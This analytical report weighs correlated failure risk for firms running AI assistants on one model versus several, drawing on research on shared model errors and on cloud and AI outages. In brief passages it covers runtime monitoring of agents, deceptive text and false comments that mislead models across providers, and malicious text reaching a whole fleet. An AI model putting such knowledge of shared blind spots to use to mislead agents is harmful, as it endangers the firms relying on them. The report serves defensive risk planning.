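Reacting quickly doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, each agent in the example would take about four irreversible actions before anyone noticed the fault. If people then took eight hours to react, the shared agent would take nearly five more and the personal assistant about 0.2. The true share may be higher in other kinds of work, because almost half of the actions came from software engineering, where it's often easy to restore an earlier version.

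As people gain experience with agents, they also seem to rely more on intervening after an agent acts. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But a software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described developers who reviewed agents' work less critically over time and lost track of what the agents had done. Both accounts may be true, but of different users. A person who interrupts an agent after it has acted needs to react faster when the agent is busier.

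Nagaraj and Lee state that a fault can be controlled at runtime only if the time to detect it plus the time to react is shorter than the time it takes to cause unacceptable damage. Raising utilisation from 3% to 73% makes the time to unacceptable damage about 24 times shorter. Detection also gets faster if it depends on the number of actions, but the time to react usually stays the same.

Knight Capital didn't meet this condition even though it had early warnings. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software, and old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and the staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, nearly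 90,000 a minute. While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there as well. The router wasn't an AI agent, but a firm with a busy agent could also miss warnings and spread a fault while trying to fix it.

### The case for one well-kept system

The case for merging is strongest if one system maintained by specialists fails far less often than a thousand neglected ones. The history of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own devices, makes this plausible. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. One team could keep up with that, but a thousand owners with other jobs probably wouldn't. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026)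 finds that such owners often lack the skills to recognise an attack or correct an unsafe setting. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 that more than 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet, although OpenClaw's designers meant it to run locally. Attackers could directly take over at least 15,000 of those copies, about 3%.

Merging is also easier to justify when the separate tools are neglected. If each separate tool has a 3% yearly chance of failing instead of 1%, the break-even ratio under the square rule falls from 91 to 32.

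But these figures compare maintained software with neglected software, and a firm doesn't have to merge its assistants to maintain them. Its IT department could install updates on all 1,000 personal assistants and block access to them from the internet, while each assistant kept its own credentials. That would give the firm much of the benefit with less to lose in each break-in. Central control doesn't guarantee good maintenance either. Knight ran its router centrally but didn't require a second technician to check installations.

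Merging has a clearer advantage when it lets everyone use a better system. Gupta shows that spreading decisions over two models can do more harm than using only the better one. If one model's typical error is twice as large as the other's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or more, the best policy is to give every decision to the better model.

However, the merged system may attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared target becomes more attractive as it grows if the attacker's potential gain increases with its size but the cost of an attack does not. A failure rate measured in a small pilot could therefore underestimate the full system's rate.

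To establish that merging is safer, researchers would have to measure yearly failure rates for shared agents and for equally well-maintained personal assistants doing the same work. If a system runs for n years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its yearly failure probability is below about 3/n. Researchers would therefore need about 300 system-years without a failure to show that shared systems have a yearly failure probability below 1%, and about 27,000 to show that they meet the 91-fold bar. No single firm can collect that much data, although an insurer or a large provider might.

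They would also need to know how damage grows with the share of work hit, since the threshold could be 1, 10 or 91 depending on that relationship. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of calibration the central unsolved problem in their framework, partly because attackers change their methods, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. A firm can at least measure how long it takes to install an urgent update, how often hired testers break in, and how many minutes its staff need to stop a busy agent in a drill.

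## Why separate copies of one model can still fail together

The comparison of 1,000 separate tools with one merged system assumed that the separate tools fail independently. In arrangement A they may not, because they all run on one model, and a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day. Keeping the assistants separate doesn't protect them from such a fault. Running them on several models might help, but only to the extent that the models differ.

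### The common-shock theorem

Nagaraj and Lee split the loss from each agent into a shared part and a private part. Taking one year as the period, the loss from a single agent is

loss = M × B + X

A common shock could be a bad model update or malicious text that works on every copy of the model. B equals 1 in a year with a common shock, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the loss per agent from the shock, and X is an agent's loss from everything that goes wrong with that agent alone. These private losses average μ and are independent of one another and of the shock.

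The theorem concerns the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent. The parameter τ sets how much of the tail counts, so τ = 99% means the worst 1% of years. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall tends to

M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

Without a common shock, it falls to μ, and a large enough fleet has almost no bad years.

Suppose M is $10,000, p is 0.5% and τ is 99%. The shock then adds $5,000 per agent ($10,000 × 0.005/0.01) to the expected shortfall, but only $50 per agent to the average yearly loss. Adding more agents doesn't lower the $5,000.

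The proof uses the law of large numbers. Across many agents, private losses average out to about μ, so the average total loss per agent is about μ in an ordinary year and about μ + M in a shock year. Shock years are 0.5% of all years, so they make up half of the worst 1%, and the average loss over that 1% includes half of M. If shocks came more often than once in 100 years, they would make up the entire worst 1%, and the floor would be the full $10,000.

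When the 1,000 tools in the earlier comparison failed independently, the average yearly loss was $100,000 and the expected shortfall was $190,000. Adding this shock raises the average to $150,000 and the expected shortfall to about $5.15 million. A $1 million reserve, which would have covered the losses in practically any year, would now run out about once in 200 years.

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, shocks have a probability of 3% and the tail is the worst 5%. If a shock adds 1 unit to each agent's loss, the floor is 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. The simulation checks the algebra but doesn't measure how likely a shock is in practice. That probability is the hardest number to estimate because an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none.

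### What four models would change

If each of the four models in arrangement C still has a 0.5% yearly chance of a shock that costs its 250 users $10,000 each, the average yearly loss from shocks is $50,000, the same as in A. How often bad years occur and how severe they are depend on how much of the risk all four models share. The table leaves out private losses.

| | Chance of any shock in a year | Chance of a shock that hits all 1,000 people | Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years |
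|---|---|---|---|
| A: one model | 0.5% | 0.5% | $5.0 million |
| C: no shared risk | 2.0% | Almost none | $2.5 million |
| C: half of each model's risk shared | 1.2% | 0.25% | $4.4 million |
| C: two-thirds of each model's risk shared | 1.0% | 0.33% | $5.0 million |

Even four fully independent models only halve the expected shortfall, because the firm is four times as likely to have some shock. If the models share two-thirds of their risk, the expected shortfall is no better than with one model. All the shock years then fit into the worst 1% of years, so the expected shortfall is 100 times the average loss. The firm would still be less likely to lose everything at once.

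So the case for C depends heavily on the shared fraction, which nobody seems to have measured directly. The closest evidence is how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How alike different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

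On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. Having the same provider added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared provider 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. Models from different companies can still make very similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer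 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a model to choose the top quarter of the same applicants to interview for the same job. If 20 employers all used one model, they would reject the same 75% of applicants. If they chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the employers spread across different models, the figure was about 20%. Using several models therefore removed most of the shared rejections but left far more than independent choices would. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct rejections.

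In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models each decide how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied in recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in pairs with higher scores on general capability tests (p = 0.001 or lower on two different tests). Having the same provider didn't predict correlation (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

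Such correlation limits what a firm gains by averaging over several models. If ρ is the average correlation between N models and σ² is the variance of one model's unexplained trades, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. By the formula, four models reduce the variance to about 0.013, and adding more could remove only another 0.003.

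The finding about providers is weaker than the one about capability. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four providers, so at most four of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, which is too few to detect effects as small as those Kim and colleagues found. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the p-values probably make the capability result look more certain than it is. But Kim and colleagues found a capability effect in the same direction with far more models, which makes the result credible. A firm that picks the four most capable models for arrangement C should expect those models to be more alike than four average ones.

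Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that the price stayed closer to the asset's true value when more of the traders ran on a language model. They then showed every trader the same eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader ran on a model, the price error rose to five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. The share of the three models' orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones.

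Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment doesn't directly test mixing families. But all three models trusted the false comments, so a market that combined them would probably have done little better. In Ross and colleagues' analysis, mixing families removes errors that come from one family's training but leaves those that come from information all the agents receive.

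### Using several models on the same task

Software engineers tried to use diversity to guard against failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

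*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of programs from a single model achieved 24% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%.

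The programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On a scale where 0 means the programs fail independently, the average pair scored 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The advantage of using different models also grew, from 0.36 on ordinary tests to 0.78 on edge cases. So a second model helps most on edge cases, even though different models also fail most alike on them.

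However, diversity didn't make up for quality. The single-model groups of five had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the mixed groups, probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial check and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

Firms can judge independence better by measuring how much models differ than by counting providers. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a provider's name is weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common models and test against the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) develops a measure that needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. If a program can compress two models' answers much more when it processes them together than separately,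 the answers share structure. The measure corrects for the answers' length and the characters they contain.

Tieman and Markou studied 38 models from 20 providers. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other equally capable groups. The researchers suggest the effect is modest partly because the available models differ so little.

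Voting can also fail altogether. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites research in which asking many models was sometimes no better than asking once, and could strengthen a misconception the models shared. Reviewing agents have the same weakness, because a reviewer built on a similar model can make the same errors it is meant to catch.

Arrangement C includes no voting. Each person's assistant runs on one model, and its errors go uncorrected unless somebody notices them. To get the gains that Nogueira and colleagues measured, the firm would have to send the same task to three or five models and pay for every answer.

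### The dispute over monoculture

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decisions depend on one model, or on several that behave alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. Other researchers worry about the opposite problem, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models reach conflicting decisions about the same person.

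In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested both ideas with 50 models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even one model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed.

That last finding matters for arrangement A, because personal settings might make copies of one model less likely to fail together. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the style of prompt hardly altered which tests a program failed. Personal settings may therefore help more with judgements about people than with tasks that have one right answer.

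A more basic objection is that "too much" agreement has no meaning without a baseline. Suppose two models each fail 20% of questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail the same 4%. But if half the questions are easy and neither model ever fails them, each must fail 40% of the hard half. Two models with no connection would then both fail the same 8% of questions, twice the simple baseline.

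In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adding question difficulty to the baseline. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

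The answer also depended on which models Jo and colleagues compared. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation fell to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample fail the same question, the method counts the question as hard, even though the models may share a weakness. It can therefore miss a real monoculture. For HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. On Hugging Face, the models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so some of the similarity there is probably real.

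If four models all misread a contract, the firm bears the loss whether they failed because the contract was hard or because they had similar training. The dispute over the cause still matters when the firm chooses a remedy, because using more varied models would help only if similar training was to blame.

Agreement on benchmarks is also a poor proxy for the shared fraction in the table above. Every model gets the same benchmark questions, but the firm's 1,000 people mostly give their assistants different tasks. A blind spot that all models share will therefore usually harm the firm a little at a time. It becomes a common shock if everybody faces the same problem at once, such as a new tax rule or a false notice in a shared document. Even then, the harm depends on the setting. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) constructs cases in which monoculture raises the chance that a whole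 social group is shut out of jobs, cases in which it lowers that chance, and cases in which it has no effect.

### Which faults arrangement C contains

Moving from A to C would therefore help with some faults much more than others.

| Fault | People exposed in A | People exposed in C |
|---|---|---|
| Bad update to one model | 1,000 | 250 |
| Outage at one provider | 1,000 | 250, unless the providers share a failed cloud |
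| Malicious text that reaches every assistant | 1,000 | 250 to 1,000, depending on how many models it works on |
| Type of task that misleads most models | Everyone with such a task | Nearly as many |
| False information in a shared document | Everyone whose assistant uses it | Nearly as many |

C helps most against a bad update, since providers change their models at different times and for different reasons. A firm can get some of the same protection in A if its provider lets customers stay on an older version for a while. It could move 50 people to the new version first and wait before moving the other 950. Nagaraj and Lee show that such a staged release lowers the floor by reducing the fraction of agents exposed to the shock. A staged release wouldn't help with a flaw that both versions contain.

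There is less evidence on malicious text. Nagaraj and Lee note that a technical exploit often fails against a different system, but a deceptive request may work on several models because it targets the task the agent performs. They consider it an open empirical question how well such requests transfer between models.

They also describe how agents on different models could fail together if they copy some of their colleagues' behaviour, and copy more of it under stress. In their example, the agents have no model or tool in common, but the copied share rises from 10% to 60% in a stressed period, and the expected shortfall is 0.292 against an average loss of 0.173. Nobody has tested the conjecture that agents copy more under stress. The effect would matter mainly to firms whose assistants act on each other's output.

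The firm has to weigh these benefits against giving up its best model for 750 of its people. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers found the best applicants when they used each company's latest model, although those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. This suggests that a firm choosing C should take the strongest model from each provider and accept that these models will share some blind spots. It can look for those by giving each model a few hundred past tasks with known answers and counting the mistakes the models have in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such measurements whenever a provider updates a model.

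## What outages of clouds and AI services show

In arrangement C, an outage at one provider should stop work for only 250 of the firm's 1,000 people, as long as the other three providers keep running. The best evidence on whether they would keep running comes from cloud computing, where companies have published detailed accounts of their largest failures. AI services have a shorter record, but three of the largest failed at overlapping times one morning in September 2026.

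### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's cloud, AWS, divides its data centres into regions, and InfoQ (2025) describes Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) as the most popular. Many AWS services there rely on DynamoDB, a database service, and find it through DNS, which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB in that region became empty, so customers and other AWS services could no longer make new connections to it.

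AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that keeps these records up to date. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into force, each working independently in a separate part of the region. The failure had five steps:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
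2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its much older one.
4. The second Enactor then deleted old plans as routine cleaning, including the one that had just come into force. This removed every address for the database.
5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

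AWS ran three Enactors so the system could survive losing one, but the fault came from two of them working at the same time.

Customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the fault began. But the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., and about four-fifths of it came after engineers had fixed the original problem.

Much of the delay arose in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and has to renew it regularly, which requires DynamoDB. While that database was unreachable, leases slowly expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without one. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it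 and ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting the management software.

Other parts of the region then fell behind. New servers started without their network settings because the system that distributes those settings was also backlogged. Automatic health checks marked some of these servers as faulty and removed working capacity from service until engineers turned off automatic removal.

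Virtual servers that were already running kept working, and customers who had copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some customers in every AWS region couldn't query Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made it check user groups through Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Slack, Snapchat and ChatGPT also had trouble. Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million.

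### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's failure spread much faster. It began in Service Control, the system that checks requests to Google's cloud against each customer's permissions and quotas. Google had released new code for it one region at a time. According to the Google incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so it never ran during the gradual release.

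That policy change, made at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June 2025, contained blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. ThousandEyes explains that the new code in each region then tried to use data that didn't exist. This made Service Control crash, restart and crash again. Google admitted, in a statement that Ventrata reproduces, that it had not put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on new code gradually. With a flag, Google would have caught the fault in its own tests.

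According to ilert, the Google Cloud outage lasted about three hours and disrupted hundreds of services, including Gmail. Most regions were stable within two hours, but us-central1 took longer because programs that had lost their connection kept retrying. BestHub gives the related reason that Google's restarting tasks overloaded the database by retrying together instead of waiting for random intervals. Google's status log, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), shows seven hours and 27 minutes from start to final resolution.

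BTW Media argues that the lack of containment mattered more than the blank fields. This is persuasive because someone will eventually enter a bad record in any large system. Google had divided its code releases by region but not its policy data, so bad data could crash the code everywhere.

Customers of other companies lost service too. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had several services fail or run badly for nearly three hours, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, lost services for two hours and 28 minutes. Tauschek explains that one of Cloudflare's storage products relied on an outside supplier that failed along with Google Cloud. A firm that had bought from both Google and Cloudflare as a precaution could have lost both.

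### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Amazon's and Google's customers had chosen to share a cloud, but the CrowdStrike outage showed that separate machines can also fail together. The machines that failed belonged to thousands of organisations and had no server in common. They shared only Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, which runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer.

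CrowdStrike sends customers new versions of Falcon and, more often, small files that tell it how to recognise new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024, one of these files used 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed since February.

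CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed in that time, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file didn't repair them. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online.

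Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is eight to eleven times its estimate for Amazon's outage, though the two figures cover different groups of companies. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million.

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, so that others would discover any faults first. Many customers had done this, but it did not protect them, because the small files went to everybody at once, whatever version a customer had chosen. Staying on an older version of a model, where the provider allows it, is a similarly limited defence for arrangement A, because the provider can still change the safety filters, routing or server software around the model for all customers on the same day.

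The CrowdStrike outage also shows that repair can be slower when systems are separate. In the Amazon outage, by contrast, engineers restored one record, and every customer could find the database again within minutes. If a bad update damaged 1,000 assistants on 1,000 laptops, the firm might have to repair each laptop, while repairing forty shared agents on central servers would take much less work. The most helpful form of separation would be updating agents at different times.

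### How the faults spread

Some of the fastest failures came from changes applied everywhere at once. In November 2025, Cloudflare changed a database permission, which doubled the size of a file that its network uses to detect automated traffic. According to Tauschek, Cloudflare then sent the oversized file throughout its network, where it caused traffic-handling software to fail. The main disruption lasted just over three hours. As at Google and CrowdStrike, the change was to data rather than to the program, and companies often check data less carefully. Shared instructions in an AI fleet are also data, so one edit can reach every agent within seconds without a software release.

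A fault can spread through hidden dependencies to systems that look unrelated, including those engineers need to repair it. When a mistyped command took down Amazon's S3 storage service in February 2017, Amazon couldn't update its public status page properly because the page's administration tool relied on S3. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Meta's network, and the internal tools its engineers needed also failed. Tauschek lists dependencies that AI providers may share: clouds, DNS services, identity services, networks and software libraries.

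A backup can also have a hidden dependency. During the October AWS outage, the website where customers request technical support moved to another region as planned. But a system that holds account data then returned incorrect data, and the website locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared for that system to fail to respond, but not for it to return incorrect data.

Recovery takes longer than the repair because everyone reconnects at once and overloads the service. This slowed recovery at both Amazon's EC2 and Google's us-central1 region. AI agents could make the overload worse, because they retry automatically and each retry may resend a long history. In Huang and Liu's experiments, AI servers stayed slow for over an hour after a five-minute burst of work, which suggests that an AI provider's customers could face the same problem.

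Large cloud failures of this kind are still fairly rare. AWS promises to publish a summary of any failure that has broad and significant effects on customers, and as of July 2026 the latest on its list was from October 2025. The 2026 cloud failure that matters most for AI services happened at the Memphis data centres of SpaceXAI, a newer supplier that makes the chatbot Grok and also rents computing power to rivals.

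### Whether a cloud fails less often than private servers

Defenders of the cloud reply that it still fails less often than the private servers it replaced. AWS claims a strong record of availability. A customer who lost service for the whole October 2025 outage, and had no other downtime that year, still had service 99.8% of the time. A small company with one server room and no technician on duty at night could easily do worse.

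The reply is hard to test properly because cloud companies publish their large failures, while most firms never publish theirs. InfoQ reports that the October outage revived a debate about leaving the public cloud or spreading systems over several regions. One outage can't settle that debate, because we would also need to know what outages customers would have had under either alternative.

Moving to a cloud could be the right choice for each firm and still increase the damage to the economy on the worst day. A firm with its own server room already has everything in one place, so moving doesn't make its own systems more likely to fail together, and the firm mainly has to compare hours of downtime. For the economy as a whole, it also matters whether firms fail at the same time. If 1,000 firms each lose 20 hours a year at different times, their customers can usually go elsewhere, but they can't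 if all 1,000 lose the same 15 hours.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 also weakens the case for private servers. A firm that kept all its own servers to avoid shared failures would still have lost them that day if they ran Windows and Falcon.

### How often AI services fail

Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analysed 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The data run to 16 April 2026 and include 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two clouds, AWS and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and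 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

This is weaker evidence of falling reliability than it looks. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, and it had almost no reports before mid-July 2025. Those quiet months make up about 195 of the 471 days and pull the median down. If every day in them had fewer reports than any later day, about 85% of the later days were above Claude's median. As Claude gained users, an ordinary problem could produce ten times the median number of reports.

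ChatGPT's higher median has the opposite effect, making the tenfold threshold harder to reach. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, yet it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including one with about 68,000 in December 2025. Its median was also lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests it had become more reliable.

The three services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in early 2026. All four had six in total a year earlier, so disruptions did increase at those three, but by much less than the headline figure.

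The providers' own figures have different weaknesses. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the uptime both companies published for the 90 days to early September 2026, and IsDown (2026) counts the incidents on their status pages in January.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published uptime over 90 days | 99.64% (ChatGPT) | 99.4% (claude.ai) |
| Downtime in those 90 days | About 8 hours | About 13 hours |
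| Downtime in a year at the same rate | About 32 hours | About 53 hours |
| Official incidents in January 2026 | 14 | 24 |
| Total length of those incidents | About 45 hours | About 89 hours |

The 89 hours IsDown counted for Anthropic are 12% of January, about 20 times the monthly downtime implied by Anthropic's published figures. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap probably exists mainly because IsDown counts the full length of an incident even if only one model returned errors to some users. The longer figure may be more realistic for an agent that needs that model.

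IsDown found no official January incidents for Google's Gemini or for Grok, but at least one of them probably had a problem that month. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026), which covers February, warns that a provider with more incidents may simply report them more openly. A firm that chose its provider by counting incidents could end up favoring one that discloses fewer of its problems.

Even by the lower figures, AI services fail more often than the large clouds. The firm's assistants would therefore lose more time to faults at the AI provider than to outages of the cloud it runs on. Using several providers would protect against many of those faults, even if they all rented servers from the same cloud.

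### 3 September 2026

On that Thursday, three providers confirmed outages that overlapped during the US morning. The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York. They combine the companies' statements and status pages, as reported by Tauschek, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

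| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None; Google listed no incident |

The evidence for an outage at Gemini consists of users' complaints and failures that outside monitors recorded. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) puts user reports about ChatGPT at more than 35,000 in the United States and 2,800 in India. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

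It is less unusual for two to overlap. If two providers have n and m incidents in a period of length T, with average lengths a and b, and the incidents are independent, then

expected number of overlaps ≈ n × m × (a + b)/T

IsDown recorded 24 incidents at Anthropic in January, averaging 3.7 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, averaging 3.2 hours. At those rates, about three overlaps would occur by chance in the 744-hour month, so an overlap is poor evidence of a common cause. But this estimate doesn't explain why three serious outages coincided, because most chance overlaps would involve small faults that few people notice.

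The case for a link is stronger between Claude and Grok, which began to fail within seven minutes of each other. At January's rate, the chance that an Anthropic incident would begin within seven minutes of any particular moment is about 0.75%. People only make this kind of calculation after noticing a coincidence, so the timing is less surprising than that figure makes it seem. But their developers have a known connection. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power at both of SpaceX's Memphis sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

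Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists Anthropic as the only user of the first site, and its *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of the second. An outage in Memphis that took down Grok therefore probably happened at the second site, where Anthropic also had chips. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI apologised that day to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI didn't name them or say what had failed.

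Anthropic did not confirm the link in its statements that day. It rents capacity from several other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro, so it may have been able to do without Memphis. Claude's problems also began a few minutes before Grok's, according to Anthropic's status page. That is weak evidence against a link, since two companies can notice the same fault at different times.

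OpenAI's outage looks separate because it began more than an hour later and OpenAI blamed a routing error. WIRED reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned an outside cause. AWS, Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad failure at the time. Most likely, one fault in Memphis disrupted Grok and possibly Claude, and ChatGPT failed independently that morning.

### When users switch to a rival

One outage may also lead to another when customers of the failed service switch to a second one and overload it. ITPro reports that some people on X suggested this had happened to ChatGPT. Tauschek considers this possible because automatic retries and switching could put extra load on the remaining providers.

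The order of events fits the theory that users leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, because both had been failing for more than an hour when ChatGPT's trouble began. But OpenAI applied its fix at 15:17, while both rivals were still down. If their users had been the main cause, the extra load should have continued for at least another hour. OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later, so the theory remains possible. Gemini's reported problems began about two minutes after ChatGPT's, which would also fit many users looking for a replacement, though some of the complaints may have come from people who blamed the wrong service.

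Even if switching did little on 3 September, it could matter in a longer outage. Suppose that load is proportional to Menlo Ventures' spending shares and that all of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI and Google. Those two would then carry 95% of the load instead of 40%, almost 2.4 times their usual amount, and they couldn't absorb that without a lot of spare capacity. If only one in ten of Anthropic's customers switched, the load on OpenAI and Google would rise by about 14%, which would be much easier to handle.

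A second provider helps a firm most when few other firms have one ready. As more firms set up automatic switching, each can rely less on its second provider during a large outage, unless it has paid for reserved capacity. The same problem arises in Gupta's model, in which financial firms all send their displaced work to one backup.

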